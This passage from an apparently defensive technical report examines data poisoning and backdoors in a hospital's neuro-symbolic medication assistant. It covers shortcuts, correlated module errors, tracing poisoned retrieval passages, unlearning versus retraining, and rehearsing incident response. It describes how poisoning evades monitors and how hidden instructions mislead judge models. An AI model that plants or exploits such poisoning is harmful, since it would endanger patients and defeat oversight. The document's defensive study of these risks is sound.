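The 15% is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacker wanted the model to give the whole-number quotient instead of the remainder, and for 8 of the 81 possible pairs of digits the two are equal. For example, 7 divided by 6 is 1, remainder 1. Unless the test excluded those pairs, a clean model would have scored about 10%.

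The thesis is also inconsistent about side effects. Its abstract says that changing the labels did not affect normal accuracy, but its conclusion mentions a 12% drop on the remainder task. Chiru acknowledges that the study used small artificial tasks, one type of model and few settings. The study somewhat supports the idea that protection depends on the task's logic in this design too, but its percentages would not be a sound basis for choosing a system.

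### Reasoning shortcuts

Even without an attack, a network can assign wrong meanings to the concepts it learns and still satisfy correct rules and give right answers in training. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate this failure with a network that learns to read digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The individual digits aren't labelled, so the network could learn the right readings, or it could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Both sums would still come out right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The mistake would appear only with a new combination, such as 4 + 3, for which the network would output 4 instead of 7.

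Their driving example is more worrying. If the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network can report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, and the car will still stop. But if someone then adds a sensible exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrians are on the street, the car may drive at people the network has reported as a red light.

The medication assistant could have the same problem with warfarin and apixaban, another drug that slows clotting. Suppose the training cases concern only orders for aspirin, and the rules require a warning if the patient takes either drug. A network that swapped the two names would get every case right. The rule engine would find no violation, and the monitor would detect no disagreement between the modules. The error would matter once a doctor ordered an antibiotic that interacts only with warfarin. Checking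 the drug name the network read against the dispensing record would expose the swap, which a comparison of final answers would miss.

An attacker might create such a shortcut by deleting the facts that distinguish two drugs. If the antibiotic's triple were missing during training, the network would not be required to distinguish warfarin from apixaban. Restoring the triple later would not correct the weights. No study described here has tested this attack, but it follows from how the shortcuts arise.

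Shortcuts can be severe even on simple benchmarks. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, report that a standard DeepProbLog model had a concept F1 of 4% on a task with handwritten digits and 25% on Kand-Logic. They then gave the model one labelled example of each concept and changed the network to classify new inputs by their distance from those examples in its embedding space. The scores rose to 96% and 94%.

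For a hospital, that is a large gain for little labelling. It also makes each labelling error more serious, because two swapped labels might be enough to teach the network the confusion the examples should prevent. A pharmacist should check every example, which is easy when there are so few.

Concept labels may help less on more realistic material. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on concept labels raised a vision-language model's concept accuracy from 0% to only 37% on the driving dataset that Corallo and colleagues used. The starting score of 0% suggests that an image counted as correct only if the model got all 21 features right, which would make 37% better than it sounds.

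A hospital could look for possible shortcuts by having software swap two concepts throughout the rules and check whether any training answer changes. If none does, the network could have learned the two concepts the wrong way round. This test can miss shortcuts that involve a longer cycle, in which one concept takes the place of a second, the second of a third, and so on. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives an example and proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

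### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand takes experts a long time, so researchers have begun to use language models to write them. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written description of a task and had them produce logical rules. The best models often produced rules similar to those of human experts. The researchers distinguish rules that are too strict, which rule out some valid answers, from rules that are too permissive, which allow invalid ones.

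They also found that errors in the rules could have little effect on the finished system's accuracy. This is reassuring for ordinary use but less so for security. If a well-trained network never produces an output that a rule forbids, leaving out that rule doesn't reduce accuracy, and the hospital would discover that it needed the rule only when someone poisoned the network.

Using one language model for both the knowledge base and the training data would add another risk. If the model misinterpreted a sentence in the prescribing policy, it might write a wrong rule and label training examples to match. The two modules would then agree because they had inherited the same error.

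### One false source behind both stores

Shared sources can cancel most of the benefit of having two modules. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network is wrong in 2% of cases and the symbolic module in 1%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02%, of cases. Now suppose the provenance records show that 20% of cases depend on facts that reached both stores from the same original source, and that 2.5% of those facts are false. Both modules are then wrong together in at least 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of cases, which is 25 times as many.

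Improving the network's reading of notes would not reduce that 0.5%, because the network would be correctly repeating something false. The errors would also be harder to notice, because a shared false fact tends to make both modules give the same wrong answer. Two modules that fail for unrelated reasons will often give different wrong answers, which triggers an alarm.

The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They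 were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened in about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a software engineering blog post. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

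About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since they had already tested and corrected it. Some parts of the problem were probably just hard, and people made the same mistakes there.

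They also point out that two earlier experiments counted an answer as correct whenever the programs agreed, which can't detect a shared error. A hospital would make the same mistake if it measured its assistant's accuracy by how often the two modules agreed.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, models from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, when about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

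Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed most of the mistakes that only one program made, but not those that several programs shared. A second module is therefore worth having even when its errors are partly related to the first module's, but multiplying the two error rates will overstate the protection.

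Neither experiment involved an attacker, who could deliberately choose a source that both modules use. Both also used a single programming problem, and the effect could be much larger or smaller for drug interactions. Knight and Leveson give the same warning about applying their result to other programs.

### Different vendors may not mean different errors

The evidence so far suggests that a hospital would not make its language models' errors independent by buying the models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly. It lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar designs as possible explanations.

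Researchers disagree about how much a common origin matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared characteristics, and also when they were more accurate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on numerical estimates and found that the errors of models from the same family were not detectably more alike than those of other models. Either way, the fact that two models come from different companies is poor evidence that their errors are independent. Neither study measured errors about prescriptions, so a hospital would have to test its own models on cases that pharmacists had already decided.

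To show with 95% confidence that both modules are wrong together in fewer than 0.02% of cases, the hospital would need to test about 15,000 cases with no joint errors. At two minutes per case, a pharmacist would need 500 hours to check the answers. Testing soon becomes impractical for rarer failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independent failure at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

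### Keeping sources, staff and tools apart

Since testing can't establish independence, the hospital has to build in as much of it as it can, starting with the provenance records. For each important interaction, software can trace the triple and the related training examples back to their original sources and list any they share. It should look past the immediate supplier, because two drug references may both rely on the same article.

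Some overlap is unavoidable. A rare interaction may have only one published study behind it, and both stores need to include that study. The hospital should then record that the two modules' agreement on this interaction counts as one piece of evidence and, where possible, check their answer against a dispensing record or a pharmacist's own case review.

Where there is a choice, the drug graph could come from a commercial reference and the training labels from the hospital's own clinicians. Any network that monitors the graph would be trained without questions generated from it. Excluding those questions makes the network less accurate, because they are useful training material. Using separate sources also creates more disagreements to investigate, since two sound sources may differ about how serious an interaction is.

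Staff should be divided in a similar way. The pharmacists who approve prescribing rules should not also approve the labels on training examples, and each group should read the evidence for itself, since a shared internal guideline could mislead both. A small hospital with two or three suitable pharmacists may be unable to separate the roles fully, and would then need an outside reviewer to take one of them.

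Shared tools are easier to overlook. The extractor that adds triples to the graph should not also label the training set, and the language model that drafts rules should not also write training examples. The drug code lists need particular attention because both modules may use them. If a list gives warfarin and a vitamin the same code, the network's labels and the rule engine's conclusions will both be wrong.

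Complete duplication is expensive. Shape of Code puts the traditional cost of N independent versions of a program at about N times the cost of one. AI tools have made extra programs much cheaper to write, but they don't supply a second set of clinical evidence or more pharmacists to review it. Knight and Leveson expected most projects to duplicate only their most critical functions. A hospital could do the same, keeping separate sources and reviewers for the few dozen drug interactions most likely to kill a patient and sharing them for the rest.

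## Containing and repairing a poisoning incident

When a false fact has reached both stores, the hospital has to remove it from both in the right order. The following incident and its numbers are invented.

The hospital imported a drug leaflet that wrongly described ibuprofen as suitable for patients on warfarin. The extractor turned the claim into a triple, a pharmacist approved it, and it went live in release 150. Over the next four weeks, software used the graph to label old cases for training and marked 400 cases involving both drugs as needing no warning. Engineers fine-tuned the network on these labels and put the new version into release 154. The network and the rule engine then both classified the combination as safe, so the monitor raised no alarm. Two weeks later, the drug vendor's update included the true interaction, and the reasoner reported a contradiction.

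### From the alarm to restored service

| Step | What staff do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop writes and preserve logs | Pause imports, the extractor, the assistant's memory and all training runs; copy both stores and the logs | Deleting the triple first would destroy evidence, and a running job could spread it further |
| 2. Switch to a safe mode | Turn off the network's proposals and any statement that two drugs are suitable together; keep the warnings on | Most warnings are still correct, and doctors need them |
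| 3. Trace the item | Follow the provenance records back to the leaflet and forward to every inferred fact, label, model and prescription | Staff can't repair items they don't know about |
| 4. Restore a trusted version | Load everything in the manifest for release 149, the last one without the false triple | Parts from different releases may not work together |
| 5. Repair derived items | Withdraw inferred facts, correct the labels, then replace the model | Each repair needs a clean source to work from |
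| 6. Test | Run trusted past cases and new cases about the affected drugs | A repair can miss something or cause a new fault |
| 7. Reopen | Start with one ward, and restart imports last | A remaining fault would reach fewer patients |

The forward trace has to include patients. If the logs list 23 people on warfarin who received ibuprofen after release 150, a pharmacist should contact their doctors that day, before anyone repairs the software.

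The backward trace leads from the triple to the extraction run and then to the leaflet. If the leaflet produced 13 other triples, staff should quarantine them all, because a document with one planted claim may contain more. They also need to find out how the leaflet got into the collection, or the next import could bring the claim back.

Release 149 doesn't contain the false triple, but it is missing six weeks of genuine updates. Until staff have reviewed those updates, the hospital could run its rules on both release 149 and the current graph, and show any warning that either produces.

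Restoring the graph alone would leave the model corrupted, because the 400 labels have already changed its weights. The rule engine would warn about ibuprofen again, but the network would still predict no warning. The error could also return to the graph if engineers had trained the extractor on the same material, because the extractor might treat an ambiguous sentence as support for the false claim and propose the triple again.

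Retraining before repairing the graph could also fail. The training software takes its labels from the graph, so it would produce the same 400 labels and train the new model on them. Staff therefore have to repair the source first, then the graph, the training set and the model, because the error spread in that order.

### Withdrawing conclusions that rested on a removed fact

Deleting the false triple leaves behind the conclusions the software inferred from it. Some of those conclusions may also follow from true facts, so deleting them all would go too far. Truth maintenance stores every conclusion with its justifications, each of which is a set of facts that is enough to support it. When someone removes a fact, the software withdraws only the conclusions that have no complete justification left.

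Suppose the graph contains these five facts, of which the first is false:

1. (ibuprofen, is suitable with, warfarin)
2. (ibuprofen, is a kind of, painkiller)
3. (paracetamol, is suitable with, warfarin)
4. (paracetamol, is a kind of, painkiller)
5. (Brand N, contains, ibuprofen)

The assistant has drawn three conclusions about patients on warfarin who are in pain.

| Conclusion | Justifications | After removing fact 1 |
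|---|---|---|
| A. Ibuprofen is an option | Facts 1 and 2 | Withdrawn |
| B. Brand N is an option | Conclusion A and fact 5 | Withdrawn, because A has gone |
| C. At least one ordinary painkiller is an option | Conclusion A; or facts 3 and 4 | Kept, because of paracetamol |

A simple version of this method can fail when facts support each other in a circle. Suppose a rule makes suitability work in both directions. The software infers (warfarin, is suitable with, ibuprofen) from fact 1, and can then infer fact 1 from that triple. If someone deletes only fact 1, the rule will recreate it. The software should withdraw everything it inferred, directly or indirectly, from the deleted fact, then restore only what it can derive again from the remaining recorded facts.

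Removing a fact can also produce new conclusions. If a rule warns about every painkiller that the graph does not list as suitable, deleting fact 1 brings back the ibuprofen warning. The justification for each conclusion must therefore also record which facts had to be absent.

For a small graph, deleting and recomputing all the inferred facts may be simpler. Truth maintenance is still useful because it gives pharmacists a list of exactly what changed. Staff can apply the same principle to training labels, keeping any that a clinician confirmed from separate evidence.

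### Answering questions while the graph contradicts itself

Staff may need several hours to decide whether the leaflet or the vendor is right. Consistent query answering, which database researchers proposed in 1999, lets a system keep answering some questions in the meantime. A repair is a set of additions and deletions that makes the data satisfy its constraints, and a minimal repair makes no unnecessary changes. The system returns only the answers that hold whichever minimal repair is applied.

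*Consistent Query Answering over SHACL Constraints* (Ahmetaj, Merkl and Pichler, 2024) studies this method for graphs with SHACL shapes. In its example, a student called Ben has two ID numbers, although the constraints allow only one. Each of the two minimal repairs deletes one of the numbers. The software can still confirm that Ben is a student and that he has an ID number, because both facts hold after either repair, but it cannot determine which number is his.

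In the hospital's graph, one minimal repair deletes the leaflet's triple and the other deletes the vendor's. If a doctor asks which drugs interact with warfarin, aspirin is an answer under both repairs, but ibuprofen is an answer under only one. A cautious method that keeps only answers found in every repair would therefore omit a true and important warning about ibuprofen. Ahmetaj and colleagues also cover "brave" answers, which need to hold in only one repair. The hospital should use brave answers for warnings, but the assistant should call two drugs suitable together only if that holds in every repair.

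Repairs that add facts need care too. The constraints require John, another student in the example, to be enrolled in a course, but he has no recorded enrolment. Repairs can enrol him in only one particular course, so every minimal repair does so. The method would then report that John takes that course, although nobody recorded it. For drug facts, a hospital should allow repairs to delete triples but not to add them.

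The method can also be slow. Ahmetaj and colleagues proved that every version they considered is intractable in the worst case, as is SHACL validation. A conflict between two triples gives two possible repairs, so 20 separate conflicts give 2^20, or about a million. The method is therefore more practical for a few disputed triples than for a badly damaged graph.

It would not have helped during the six weeks before the vendor's update. The false triple contradicted nothing in the graph, so the only minimal repair was the unchanged graph. "Ibuprofen is suitable with warfarin" held in that repair, so the software would have returned it as a consistent answer.

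### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

A rule engine can list the triples that produced each warning. Tracing an answer to its sources is harder when a language model wrote it from several retrieved passages, or when the provenance records are incomplete. Xu and colleagues found four defence papers on keeping a knowledge store sound. Two of them describe ways to trace such answers, and largely the same team wrote both.

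*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the earlier system, RAGForensics. The system starts with a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It retrieves the five most relevant passages and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether it is true. It sets aside the suspicious passages and retrieves more until it finds at least five that look harmless.

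RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly across three attacks and three question sets. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless passages and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones. It remained accurate when the attacker added a sentence claiming that the passage supported the correct answer.

Those results did not hold for every kind of attack. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested RAGForensics on nine attacks, including four that make a system refuse to answer. On one collection, RAGForensics missed 61% to 80% of the poisoned passages in those four. Even after the flagged passages were removed, the four attacks succeeded 68% to 93% of the time. The paper attributes this to instructions hidden in the passages, which misled the language model judging them.

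Their newer system, RAGOrigin, scores each passage instead of having a model judge whether it is poisoned. The scores measure how similar the passage is to the question, how well a language model can predict the question from it, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. RAGOrigin then averages the scores and divides the passages into two groups, treating the higher-scoring group as poisoned. It missed at most 1% of poisoned passages in the main tests and wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless ones. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. Because the software always forms two groups, it can flag passages even when none are poisoned, so staff should first establish that the store caused the error.

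RAGForensics suggests removing the suspicious passages and asking the question again. If the wrong answer remains, the paper concludes that it did not come from an attack and that the language model probably learned it in training. That conclusion could be wrong in a hybrid system. In the ibuprofen incident, the answer might persist because the same false triple had also poisoned the model. The hospital should therefore inspect the training set if the error persists.

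Each of the 400 labels in this incident carries the identifier of the triple it came from, so software can find them all with one search. Without such records, staff would have to work backward from the model. *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method that needs only the trained model and one poisoned test example. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output.

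### Retraining, fine-tuning or unlearning

The hospital has three ways to repair the network. It can restore the weights from before the bad fine-tuning and repeat the training with corrected labels. It can train the corrupted model further on correct examples. Or it can try machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples.

In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) compared these options on Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They poisoned about 10% of the fine-tuning data so that certain phrases made the model answer with science-fiction nonsense. They gave the unlearning methods only about 40 of the 799 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset, Dolly, and three times as many clean ones. The table also shows results for a larger dataset, Alpaca, for which they reported the fall in attack success and the time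 taken.

| Repair | Attack success on Dolly | Fall on Alpaca, in percentage points | Hours on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on the small clean set | 86.0% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Unlearning: Fisher | 83.0% | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Unlearning: gradient ascent | 25.3% | 9.0 | 0.09 |
| Unlearning: LoReUn | 21.4% | 16.0 | 0.11 |
| Unlearning: RapidUn | 15.3% | 29.0 | 0.13 |
| Retraining from a clean model | 5.0% | 96.7 | 10.01 |

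Zhao and colleagues emphasise that RapidUn, their own method, was 77 times as fast as retraining. But on Alpaca it reduced the attack's success rate by less than a third as much. Retraining lowered the rate by 96.7 percentage points, so the rate must have started at least that high, and it was still at least 67.7% after RapidUn. Retraining took ten hours on one graphics processor, which a hospital could easily manage when patients' safety is at stake.

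The poor result for fine-tuning is not conclusive, because that test used only about 120 clean examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) trained poisoned models further on all the remaining clean data, using up to 10% of the original compute. In one test, 750 poisoned images had lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Further training raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But the same approach usually failed to remove attacks aimed at particular inputs. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy could therefore think it had repaired a model that still gave the attacker's answer to targeted inputs.

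The study tested eight repair methods, including further training, and gave each one the complete list of poisoned examples. None matched retraining across the different attacks and models. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the poisoned examples, worked well against some attacks on the image classifier. But in the test with 750 poisoned images, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10%, no better than random guessing. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success at removing poisoning varied greatly with the type of attack.

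Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples shift a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the shift takes more training. The shift is also in directions that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean data does little to reverse it.

Unlearning can also replace one wrong answer with another. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this happens with gradient ascent. Suppose a trigger makes the assistant's network read warfarin as vitamin C with probability 0.90, as vitamin D with probability 0.08 and correctly as warfarin with probability 0.02. A step of gradient ascent changes the scores behind these probabilities in proportion to

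- vitamin C: 0.90 − 1 = −0.10
- vitamin D: +0.08
- warfarin: +0.02

Vitamin D's score rises four times as fast as warfarin's. The network may soon stop giving the attacker's answer, "vitamin C", and a test that looks only for that answer would then pass. Staff should instead test whether the network gives the correct answer.

Chapagain and colleagues propose training the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. This suits backdoors when staff know the trigger or can reconstruct it. It would not help with the false ibuprofen fact, which has no trigger, because the model must still respond to the word "ibuprofen" but give a different answer.

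Retraining fails if unidentified poisoned examples remain in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again (Schoepf, 2024). Unlearning from a partial list of the poisoned examples may then be worth trying, and *Potion*, the same paper, presents a method for this. Unlearning may also be the only repair available if another company pretrained the model and the hospital has no clean version, although replacing the model would be safer.

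In this incident, the hospital should retrain because it has clean earlier weights and a complete list of the labels derived from the triple. It can use release 149's model in the meantime, which removes the main reason to accept a faster but less reliable repair.

### Testing before reopening

Staff should first test the repaired system on the hospital's trusted cases, then on many orders that combine warfarin and ibuprofen, with varied wording, doses and patients. They should also test orders with related painkillers such as naproxen, because a model trained on 400 false labels about ibuprofen may have generalised from them to similar drugs.

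The hospital should also run one full cycle of extraction and training on a test copy. If the false triple or its labels reappear, staff have missed a source. Staff can lower the monitor's alarm threshold for this group of drugs for several weeks after reopening.

### Rehearsing on test copies

A hospital can test its response plan by planting harmless marked entries in a copy of the system that handles no real patients. Someone outside the response team should choose the entries and keep the only list. False interactions between discontinued drugs would work well because they look ordinary but could do little damage if one reached the live system. A made-up drug name would be too easy to spot.

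The first rehearsal should plant entries only in the graph, and the second only in the training set. The third should plant matching entries in both, so that the two modules agree on the false facts and the monitor is no help. Each rehearsal needs the same four measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Share found | Planted entries found, divided by all those planted | Small numbers: finding 18 of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 68% to 99% |
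| Time to detection | Median time from planting to the first alarm | Leaving out entries that nobody found |
| False alarms | Genuine entries that staff quarantined or deleted | Counting only the alarms that led to a full investigation |
| Time to full repair | Time from the alarm until no derived item contains or repeats the planted fact | Stopping the clock once the graph is clean |

The last measure requires a test of the network's weights, and Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a suitable one. They add a small amount of random noise to some training examples and save a record of it. The noise hardly affects the model's answers, but it leaves a faint trace in the weights. For each marked example, they calculate

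score = (g · ξ) / (ε × ‖g‖)

Here ξ is the saved noise, ε is its standard deviation, and g measures how the model's error responds to small changes in the original example. If the noise has no remaining influence, the scores average about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. With 400 marked examples, the average has a standard error of 1/√400, or 0.05. An average of 0.2 would be four standard errors above 0, which is strong evidence that the repair was incomplete.

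The noise test showed that none of the eight methods had completely removed the marked data. Most had looked successful on a more common test, which tries to tell from a model's errors whether it trained on a particular example. The noise test can't show whether a model gives false drug advice, so the hospital should also ask the network about the planted interactions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", similarly argues for testing whether the behaviour has gone, not just whether the model avoids repeating certain outputs.

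Comparing the three rehearsals can reveal a problem that doesn't appear when only one store is poisoned. Suppose the team needs one day to repair the graph, three days to repair the training set, and two weeks when the entries are in both. The likely cause is that a program keeps copying the error from one store back into the other. The logs would show which program it is, and the team could add it to the list of those it pauses in the first step.
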